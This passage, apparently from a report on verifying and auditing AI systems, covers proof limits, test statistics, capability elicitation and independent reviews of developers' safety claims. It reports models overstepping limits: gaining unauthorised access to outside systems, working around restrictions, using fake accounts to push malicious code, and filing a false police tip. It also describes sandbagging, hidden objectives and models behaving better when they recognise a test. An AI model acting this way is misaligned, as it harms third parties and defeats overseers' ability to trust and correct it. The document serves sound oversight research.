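The warning about politics has the best historical support. Decoupling was real, but opponents of a test ban assumed it would work almost perfectly, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity. Governments could have the same argument about hidden training runs. To limit that dispute, Daley wants scientists from rival countries to test monitoring methods together before negotiators take fixed positions. A group of seismologists did this for about two decades before the 1996 test-ban treaty, but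 AI is changing too quickly for governments to wait that long.

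## What can be proved about a system's behaviour, and what testing can show

Suppose two governments let inspectors into each other's data centres to check compliance with a rule that no AI model may explain how to make a nerve agent. Even an inspector with a complete copy of a model would have to work out how it will answer requests that nobody has typed yet. The inspector could try to prove that the model obeys the rule for every possible request, which computer scientists call formal verification, or test many requests and generalise from the answers. Both methods have mathematical limits that friendlier governments and better access wouldn't remove.

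### Why no checker works for every program

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property of behaviour depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. An example is printing the password for at least one input. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which can be checked by counting.

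*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof, which starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can always determine whether a program will eventually stop. If one existed, a programmer could use it to write a new program that takes the text of any program, checks whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, the new program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible.

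Suppose a company sells a checker that can always tell whether a program will ever print a secret password. To find out whether program A stops, a customer could write a program B that silently runs A and then prints the password. B prints the password exactly when A stops, so the checker could be used to solve the halting problem, which means that no such checker can exist. The same argument applies to any other non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, with a different last step for B.

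Rice's theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, always answers and is never wrong. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" is still possible, and so are proofs about particular programs. For example, we can prove that a one-line program that prints the number 7 will never print the password. Engineers can also design programs to be easy to check, for example by using only loops that run a fixed number of times, so that every program stops.

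The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A checker could in principle go through every state of a finite machine, but there may be far too many to check in practice. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has about 10^44 positions. A computer that examined a billion positions a second would need about 3 × 10^27 years to examine them all.

A language model is also finite if its weights are fixed and its prompts and answers have a maximum length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that checking a model from its answers alone may require trying every prompt up to that length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 prompts of just 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A practical proof therefore has to cover huge groups of prompts at once, which is possible only if the prompts share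 some structure.

### Predicting a system that is smarter than its inspectors

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its goals. A person who could predict all the system's decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the premise that it is smarter than any person.

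People can sometimes predict what a system will achieve without knowing what it will do at each step. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion in 1997, couldn't predict each of its moves. If they could, they could have beaten the champion themselves. But anyone could have predicted that Deep Blue would beat an ordinary club player. As a chess program improves, people become more confident that it will win, even though its next move becomes harder to predict.

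Yampolskiy discusses this reply and accepts that some predictions are possible. People can also rule out certain actions without being as smart as the system. A beginner can know that a chess program won't move a bishop like a knight if separate software rejects illegal moves. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) concede in *Impossibility Results in AI* that the proof relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence and leaves room for imperfect but sufficiently precise predictions. They ask how much predictability would be enough, which seems a more useful question than whether perfect prediction is possible.

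However, the chess reply depends on knowing the program's goal. Programmers gave Deep Blue its goal, and the rules of chess limit the ways of reaching it. Suppose a hospital asks a very capable AI system to shorten its waiting list. The managers may correctly predict that the list will get shorter without knowing whether the system will schedule more operations or delete patients' names. Predicting the outcome is reassuring only if the prediction covers everything people care about, because, as Yampolskiy points out, most ways of reaching a goal have bad side effects.

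*On monitorability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2024) adds that monitors can't reliably foresee some of an advanced system's capabilities before they appear. This is plausible, but researchers have predicted other capabilities from smaller models.

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that a proof is only as trustworthy as whoever or whatever checks it. Each checker needs another to check it, and the chain usually ends with a human being, whose brain nobody can verify. More checking can make an error less likely but cannot rule it out, so he concludes that AI is unverifiable.

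The premise is correct, but it applies equally to a proof that a bridge will stand. If three independent checkers each miss 1% of errors, all three will miss a given error one time in a million. Most people would accept that risk, though real checkers often make the same mistakes. Yampolskiy writes that more computing can provide more assurance, and that his own argument is not certain to be correct "but probably is".

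### A theorem about systems that rewrite themselves

A proof about one version of a system may not hold after the system changes. Gumbau Mezquita asks whether an algorithm could determine in advance if a system that rewrites its own program will still be safe afterwards.

His theorem assumes that a fixed procedure rewrites each program into its next version, and that the new version's behaviour depends only on the old one's, not on how the old version's code was written. It also assumes that at least one safe program becomes unsafe when rewritten, and that a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe both before and after the rewrite. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rewrite will change it from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe.

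The proof applies Rice's theorem a second time. Keeping the same status through a rewrite is a property of behaviour. The silent program has this property and the safe program that becomes unsafe lacks it, so the property is non-trivial.

The theorem hardly depends on the assumption that a silent program is unsafe, because Rice's theorem needs only one program whose status stays the same after the rewrite and one whose status changes. The assumption seems odd, since a program that does nothing is usually harmless, but it would suit a rule such as "always answer an emergency call".

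Gumbau Mezquita then draws the stronger conclusion that no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be safe, even if people know that the current one is. This doesn't follow from his assumptions. A procedure that replaces every program with the same unsafe one satisfies all the assumptions, but the next version is predictably unsafe. The conclusion is true for some rewriting procedures but not for all. His further claim, that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, is therefore too broad.

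Gumbau Mezquita also describes several ways around the theorem. Engineers can restrict the system to a small set of changes that never turn a safe program into an unsafe one. They can also make the system stop after each change until somebody has checked the new version, or require it to supply a proof that each change is safe. These measures take time and limit what the system can change. For example, a system that has to supply proofs can't make a safe change if the proof is too long to check. He also concedes that whether a particular system will ever become unsafe is an empirical question. The theorem is a good reason to check each new version of a model.

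### What tools can prove about neural networks

Researchers who want to prove something about a real neural network usually choose a narrow property, most often local robustness. For example, a network that recognises a picture as a stop sign should still do so after any change that alters no pixel by more than a tiny amount. A proof covers every picture altered in this way, including those that nobody has tested.

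Neural network verification tools pass ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example with two inputs, a and b, that each lie between −1 and 1. One unit computes a + b, another computes a − b, and a third adds the two results. The answer is always 2a, which lies between −2 and 2. A simple tool tracks only the range of each result, −2 to 2, and so calculates that their sum lies between −4 and 4. If a safety rule requires the answer to stay below 3, this tool cannot prove that the network meets the rule, even though it does.

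Better tools keep track of how each result depends on the original inputs. If that doesn't settle the question, they divide the problem into smaller parts and try again, which can take a very long time. Many networks use units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. A network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 (about 10^90) combinations of "zero" and "pass on". Tools can often rule out large groups of combinations at once, but no known method is fast in every case.

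Memory also limits what can be proved, because standard tools have to fit their calculations onto a single chip. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the network's weights over two chips, which cut peak memory use by 34–39% on some wide networks without changing the results.

Researchers compare their verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 13 tools. The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, proving that the network had the stated property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows some of the networks and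 what the tools had to prove or disprove about them.

| Network | Number of weights | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice to turn follows set rules across whole ranges of flight conditions |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
| Two image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | The label stays the same under small pixel changes |
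| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when one or more pixels change |

The collision-avoidance network is the most encouraging case because its rules concern what the aircraft should do, but it has only five inputs. The properties checked for VGGNet16, a much larger network, are much narrower.

Language models are larger still. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights, about 500 times as many as VGGNet16. It is also a transformer, a more complicated design, and has about 900,000 times as many weights as the larger of the two vision transformers. The researchers who supplied those two deliberately made them shallow and narrow so that the tools could handle them.

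Some researchers have begun to prove properties of small language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for BERT-tiny, a very small model that judged whether film reviews were positive. The method proved that tiny changes to the input would not change the model's judgement for 27 to 29 of 30 samples. The same work extends to GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million weights.

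Developers can train a network so that proofs about it are easier, but it then tends to make more mistakes. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that sorts small pictures into ten categories and gets 83.5% of them right. For 66% of the pictures, the verification tool α,β-CROWN proved that the answer was right and would stay right if each pixel changed by up to 2/255. The tool ran out of time after 1,000 seconds on another 6.6%. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to withstand changes of up to 8/255, it got 57% right, and the tool proved robustness for 35%.

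The tools also make mistakes, as Yampolskiy's argument would suggest. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. An unfinished tool did so 955 times, the fourth-placed tool 94 times and the winner once. The second-placed tool made no such errors, although its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. To catch mistakes, the organisers include some problems with known answers. They eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

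Faster tools will probably allow proofs about larger networks. Stating the property to be proved is harder. "No pixel changes by more than 1/255" is precise, but nobody has a formula for "doesn't help anyone make a nerve agent". Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* by letting a human moderator or another AI model judge which answers are harmful. Any guarantee then depends on that judge's definition of harm, including its mistakes.

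One set of problems in the competition tests what can be proved about two networks that each sort sentences into two classes. One network detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers rewrote a sentence in many ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting points. The tools then tried to prove that the network puts every point in the box in the right class. A company could use such a network as a filter for a larger model. But the proof doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box or the language model that produces the numbers, and the network has only about 4,000 weights.

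### What a clean test record shows

For most questions about a large model's behaviour, inspectors therefore have to rely on tests. Suppose they run n independent trials, chosen at random from the situations in which people will use the model, and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is:

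p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, a standard result that Nazeri and colleagues apply to language models in a slightly different form. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table shows what the bound means for a model that people use a billion times a day.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
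|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Three million trials without a failure are still consistent with a thousand failures a day in use. That rate may be acceptable if a failure is a rude answer, but not if it is a working recipe for a nerve agent. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that.

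Judging the trials also takes a lot of time. If a person needs one minute per answer, three million answers will take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work. An automatic judge is faster but may miss failures. If it catches only 80% of them, inspectors will need 3.75 million trials with no detected failures to reach the same bound. Even with a judge that catches every failure, a single failure raises the total needed to about 4.7 million trials, and inspectors can't discard that failure and start again.

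Even a correct procedure sometimes passes a bad model. A regulator that runs three million trials on each of twenty models, all with failure rates of exactly one in a million, should expect about one to show no failures by chance.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose inspectors write 3,000 prompts and collect 1,000 answers to each, for three million answers in total. If failures depend mainly on the prompt, they have effectively run only 3,000 trials. Finding no failures would then show only that fewer than about one in 1,000 prompts causes them.

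### When use differs from the tests

The bound applies only to situations like those in the tests. Suppose a model fails on one in 1,000 questions about children's drug doses, and never on anything else. If such questions make up one in 10,000 of the test prompts, the overall failure rate is one in ten million, and the model has about a 74% chance of passing three million trials without a failure. If a children's hospital then uses the model, and half its questions are about doses, it will see a failure about once in every 2,000 questions, which is 5,000 times the overall rate on the test prompts.

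A change in settings can have a similar effect. Nazeri and colleagues sampled a model's answers to the same prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are. They found no harmful answers at 0.7 but four at 1.0. Developers may also give a model new tools after the tests, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

Gumbau Mezquita describes an extreme case in which a system changes between rounds of testing. It passes every test in each round but always fails on the next untested input. He claims only that a perfect test record doesn't logically rule this out, not that it is likely to happen by accident.

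Random testing can also miss failures that someone looks for on purpose. If one prompt in a trillion gets past a model's safeguards, ordinary users may almost never type it, and three million random trials will almost certainly miss it. But a criminal who finds that prompt can use it every day and sell it to others, and the failure rate for these people may be close to 100%.

Attackers can improve on random search by studying which prompts nearly worked and changing them slightly. If this makes each attempt 1,000 times more likely to succeed, a system that fails on one in a million random prompts will fail on one in 1,000 of the attacker's, and 3,000 attempts will give a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker could run that many attempts on a computer in an afternoon.

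Inspectors can search for failures in the same way, but they can't apply the 3/n formula to the results, because their attempts are neither random nor independent. Finding nothing also doesn't prove that no failures exist. For example, one set of problems in the 2026 competition contains counterexamples designed to be hard for standard search methods to find. If ten skilled people spend a month trying to break a model and fail, a regulator learns roughly how hard the model is to break for a team of that size using those methods. A larger team, or one with a better search program, could still succeed.

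## Auditing what an AI model can do and how it behaves

An audit is an outside check of what a developer claims about an AI model. Auditors first agree with the developer on which claim to check and how much access they will have. They then try to bring out the model's full ability, run their tests, decide what the results mean, and write a report. If ten skilled people try to break a model and fail, they have completed only the testing. How much their failure shows depends on the other steps, for example on whether they tested the version the public will use.

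### Choosing a claim to check

A useful safety claim names a version of the model, something it can or cannot do, and the conditions. "Our model is safe" is too vague to check. Under OpenAI's safety policy, for example, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important computer systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. To test for this, auditors need a well-protected target and must not help the model, but they still have to decide how many systems count as "many".

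Claims about behaviour tend to be vaguer than claims about capability. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra model as "better aligned" than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that it behaves more as its developers intend. OpenAI's own tests make this somewhat more specific by measuring whether the model respects security limits and stays within what users have authorised. Auditors could repeat those tests, but a model with a better average score could still behave worse in some situations.

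The burden of proof also matters, because a single good demonstration can show that a model is able to do something, but it is harder to show that it is unable. Before finishing its tests of Astra, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level. This wording is cautious because the developer must then treat the model as dangerous until there is good evidence that it isn't.

Auditors can check a large claim more easily if it is broken into smaller ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there is a low danger of misalignment, meaning that a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The argument rests on eight smaller claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, and that an unknown, severe fault affecting the model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Auditors can test each claim separately and assess how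 much of the argument still holds if one fails.

### What auditors may see

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues compare several kinds of access that auditors can have. The table shows the main ones. Auditors who can see a model's internals can also send it prompts. Access to company documents and staff is separate and complements both.

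| Access | What auditors can do | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Send prompts and judge the answers | Faults that none of their prompts triggers |
| Model internals | Read the weights, record the model's calculations and retrain it | Careless use or weak security inside the company |
| Company documents and staff | Study training data, internal tests and incident records, and question employees | Faults that the company hides or has not noticed itself |

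An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how much access matters. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the hidden aim, and the team that could only send prompts did not. The sample was small and the training data contained strong clues, though a real developer's training data may contain clues too.

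Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use differences like these to define four assurance levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they can justify. At the first level, auditors have limited time and access to examine particular AI systems, much as most outside testers do today. At the second, they see more of the company's confidential information, examine the company as a whole, and rely less on what it tells them. The third requires deeper and more continuous access, so that auditors can rule out many of the ways a company might mislead them. The fourth would hold up even against a company determined to deceive its auditors, making it strong enough for a treaty between rival states.

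Brundage and colleagues say the highest level is not yet feasible because auditors lack the technical means to rule out deception. Auditors would have to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company runs, that nobody has edited the records, and that a more powerful model isn't running in another data centre. The last check is another instance of the completeness problem.

### Bringing out the model's full ability

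A low score on a capability test can mean that a model is weak or that the testers used it badly. Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who asks an ordinary model to break into a network may learn only that it refuses. To measure ability, testers ask for a version without those safeguards and give it suitable software, plenty of time and several attempts. Researchers call this elicitation.

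The software used with a model can matter as much as the model itself. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that adding a cheap piece of software then closed the gap between the models. A regulator who used the first ranking to decide which models needed strict controls would have left out models that could soon do much the same thing.

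Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but a criminal who can try 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20). Testers should therefore allow about as many attempts as a real attacker could make, unless a failed attempt would alert the victim.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues studied this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. Training a model on a few high-quality examples of the task was often enough to do this.

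This is encouraging, but auditors can use the method only if the developer lets them retrain the model and somebody can supply good examples. Good examples become harder to supply as models surpass the best human experts. It may also be easier to recover a hidden ability from a model that researchers trained to hide it than from one that came to hide it in some other way. Anthropic lists the possibility of stronger hidden abilities as a limitation of its own argument.

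### A test on a simulated company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack harms nobody. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

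Earlier cyber ranges contained a weak path that the builders had planted for models to find, but the Zero Energy range has no planted path. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models can find and use an attack path on their own in a network that experts have designed to be secure. A success is more informative here because the model has found a path that nobody planted, but a failure is less informative because the network might have no usable path.

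AISI ran the models without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off. Nobody was watching the network for intruders or trying to remove them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results, and Constantin adds the times and costs.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
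| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

One run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra has only 11 completed runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving that run out is reasonable, and counting it as a failure would hardly change the overall result.

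AISI also set up the range incorrectly, giving the models more access at the start than it had intended, which may have made the test easier. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures suggest that the mistake alone did not make the network easy. Repeating the test with the correct setup would show how much the extra access helped.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence about this network, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed against other companies. To estimate that, AISI would need many different networks, and this one took five months.

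AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical. They fit the second part of OpenAI's definition, about attacking well-protected targets from a general goal, better than the first part, which concerns many real systems. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. The test probably overstates what an ordinary user could do to a well-run company, because real companies often have staff who look for intruders and the public version of the model has its safeguards on.

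The median cost of $168 is still worrying, because an attacker who got hold of a model without safeguards could afford to try hundreds of networks and would need only a few of them to be unmonitored.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer. A test that the latest models always pass can't show whether the next model is better, except by how quickly and cheaply it passes. AISI now has to build another range while developers keep releasing models.

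### Why good behaviour is harder to confirm

Ability tests examine what a model can do when it tries, while behaviour tests examine what it will do when nobody has told it to misbehave. Finding a fault proves it exists, but a clean record, however long, only puts an upper bound on how often the model fails in situations like those tested.

During an AISI test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). This single case shows that the model could behave this way, at least with its cyber safeguards off. Newer models did better in later tests, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models recognizing that they were being tested.

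The two explanations predict the same test results but very different behaviour afterwards. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 100 situations that it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, 1,000 tests should produce about one case of misbehaviour, a rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, and the testers have a 37% chance of seeing none. If the model recognises 99% of tests, that chance rises to about 90%, and running ten times as many tests would only bring it back to 37%.

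Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often the model writes that it may be in one. Developers report these counts in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported such statements in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests. Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) that outside testers at Apollo Research had seen high levels of evaluation awareness. Apollo found no serious misbehaviour, but concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

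These counts are hard to interpret. A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, which would make the true rate of recognition higher. It may also write that a situation looks artificial and then do what it would have done otherwise. Testers can compare its behaviour in transcripts with and without such remarks, but the tests a model recognises may differ in other ways from those it does not.

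More realistic tests should help. A tester can copy the files, interruptions and spelling mistakes of real work, or replay requests from real users. But this is harder when the dangerous situation is rare. Few companies have a real record of an AI system discovering that it could copy its own weights, so testers have to invent one, and the invented record may contain small signs that it was made up.

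### Incidents outside the test

Records of what models did in ordinary use, or when a test went wrong, provide evidence that does not depend on testers writing a realistic scenario. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking part in hacking tests with their cyber safeguards switched off. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet.

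Anthropic found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. In August, staff assembling material for METR, the independent evaluation group, came across the missed transcripts and found a fourth incident in them, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

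The wider search is much stronger evidence than the first one. It also rediscovered all four known incidents, which is a useful but small check. A method that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the search might do worse on other kinds of incidents.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. One is motivated reasoning, in which a model finds excuses for what it was going to do anyway. The other is a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. This explanation seems fair, because better security could have kept the models off the internet but would not have removed either fault.

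Anthropic published a further account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on October 9, 2026. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

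In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The delay seems to have harmed nobody, but two months would have been long enough for a wrongful arrest if a model had sent a convincing accusation against a named person.

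Outsiders know about most of these cases because Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found. If the public judges developers by the number of incidents they disclose, a company that never looks will appear safest. Auditors who can see company records should ask how a developer searches for incidents before comparing incident totals.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Auditors can also check a developer's reasoning. METR did this for Anthropic several times in 2026 and often judged the risk more favourably than it judged the evidence.

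In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On this evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a whole field. In an earlier review, METR (2026) also agreed that the risk of the same model sabotaging its users' or developers' work was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak.

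Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August report, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. The company bases its view partly on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to produce misaligned models, a study of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It considers a severe, hidden fault of the most general kind "very unlikely", although it judges that most of these lines of evidence show only that such a fault is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

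Weaker pieces of evidence can together support a stronger conclusion if they are independent. If the odds of a hidden fault start at even and each of four independent findings divides them by three, the probability of a fault falls from 50% to about 1%. But if all four findings depend on the same tests, and the model can recognise those tests, they may provide little more evidence than one finding, which would leave the probability at 25%. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

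In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

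Limited capabilities are a real reason for reassurance, because they limit the harm a model can do even if it is inclined to behave badly. But METR's conclusion depends on those limits, so it will stop holding as models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing and prompted only minor changes, which didn't alter the conclusions. On October 15 the company had announced much broader access for future work. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff would have almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

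In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used private data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. If METR is right, any conclusion based on the limits of current models will go out of date about twice as quickly as before.

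Readers can't check this estimate. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious concern, since a safety audit that helped others build dangerous models faster would defeat its purpose, but withholding the evidence also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they have to rely on its judgement. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

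Like Coe and Vaynman's neutral inspector, METR is useful in this role only if both the company and the public trust it. A second group with the same access could make its own estimate before seeing METR's. If the two estimates were close, that would be reassuring even if neither group could publish the data.

METR and Anthropic also disagreed about whether the company had reached a safety-policy threshold meant to give early warning that AI is speeding up AI research. In August Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, although its best task-based tests had become too easy to be informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also thought Anthropic had understated how much AI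 was speeding up research.

On November 10 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it had not relied on observations of current models. The policy allows either basis, but the difference matters to an auditor because an outsider can check a measured speed-up against the records, while a company can revise its expectations on its own.

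Anthropic appears often here partly because it has let outsiders see a lot. METR has also worked inside other companies, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### Reading a model's internals

If a model can recognise tests, auditors want evidence besides its answers. A model calculates a great many numbers between reading a prompt and producing an answer. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these numbers that are associated with a particular idea, such as "this is a test", and then strengthen or weaken a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

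When Anthropic's researchers weakened patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This suggests that recognising tests had made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was, which testers could not have learned by counting its remarks about tests. The experiment doesn't show exactly how large this effect was, because weakening a pattern can also disturb a model in other ways.

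Researchers once hoped to explain everything a model does in terms of its internal workings. Auditors could have used such an explanation as a kind of blueprint. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey announced in December that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from this goal because a complete explanation had proved difficult to achieve. The team will concentrate on safety work that can be useful within 18 months.

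Lindsey is more optimistic about tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools on its working systems. An auditor could use such a tool to look for signs that a model has recognised a test or is hiding an aim, and then design further tests based on the findings. But the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

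Translations of what a model is "thinking" are hard to check, because a fluent sentence can be wrong and researchers have no reference translation to compare it with. They can test a tool on models they have trained to have a known fault, as Marks and colleagues did with a hidden objective. But a fault that arises by accident may look different inside the model, so a tool that finds 95% of planted faults could find a much smaller share of accidental ones.

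Inspectors from rival countries would also have to agree on how to interpret their findings. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can validate independently against objective standards. A neutron count from a missile container, for example, means much the same to Russian and American inspectors. Fujimoto and Benz argue that interpretability does not yet provide conclusive evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept. Two laboratories could easily draw different conclusions from the same pattern inside a model.

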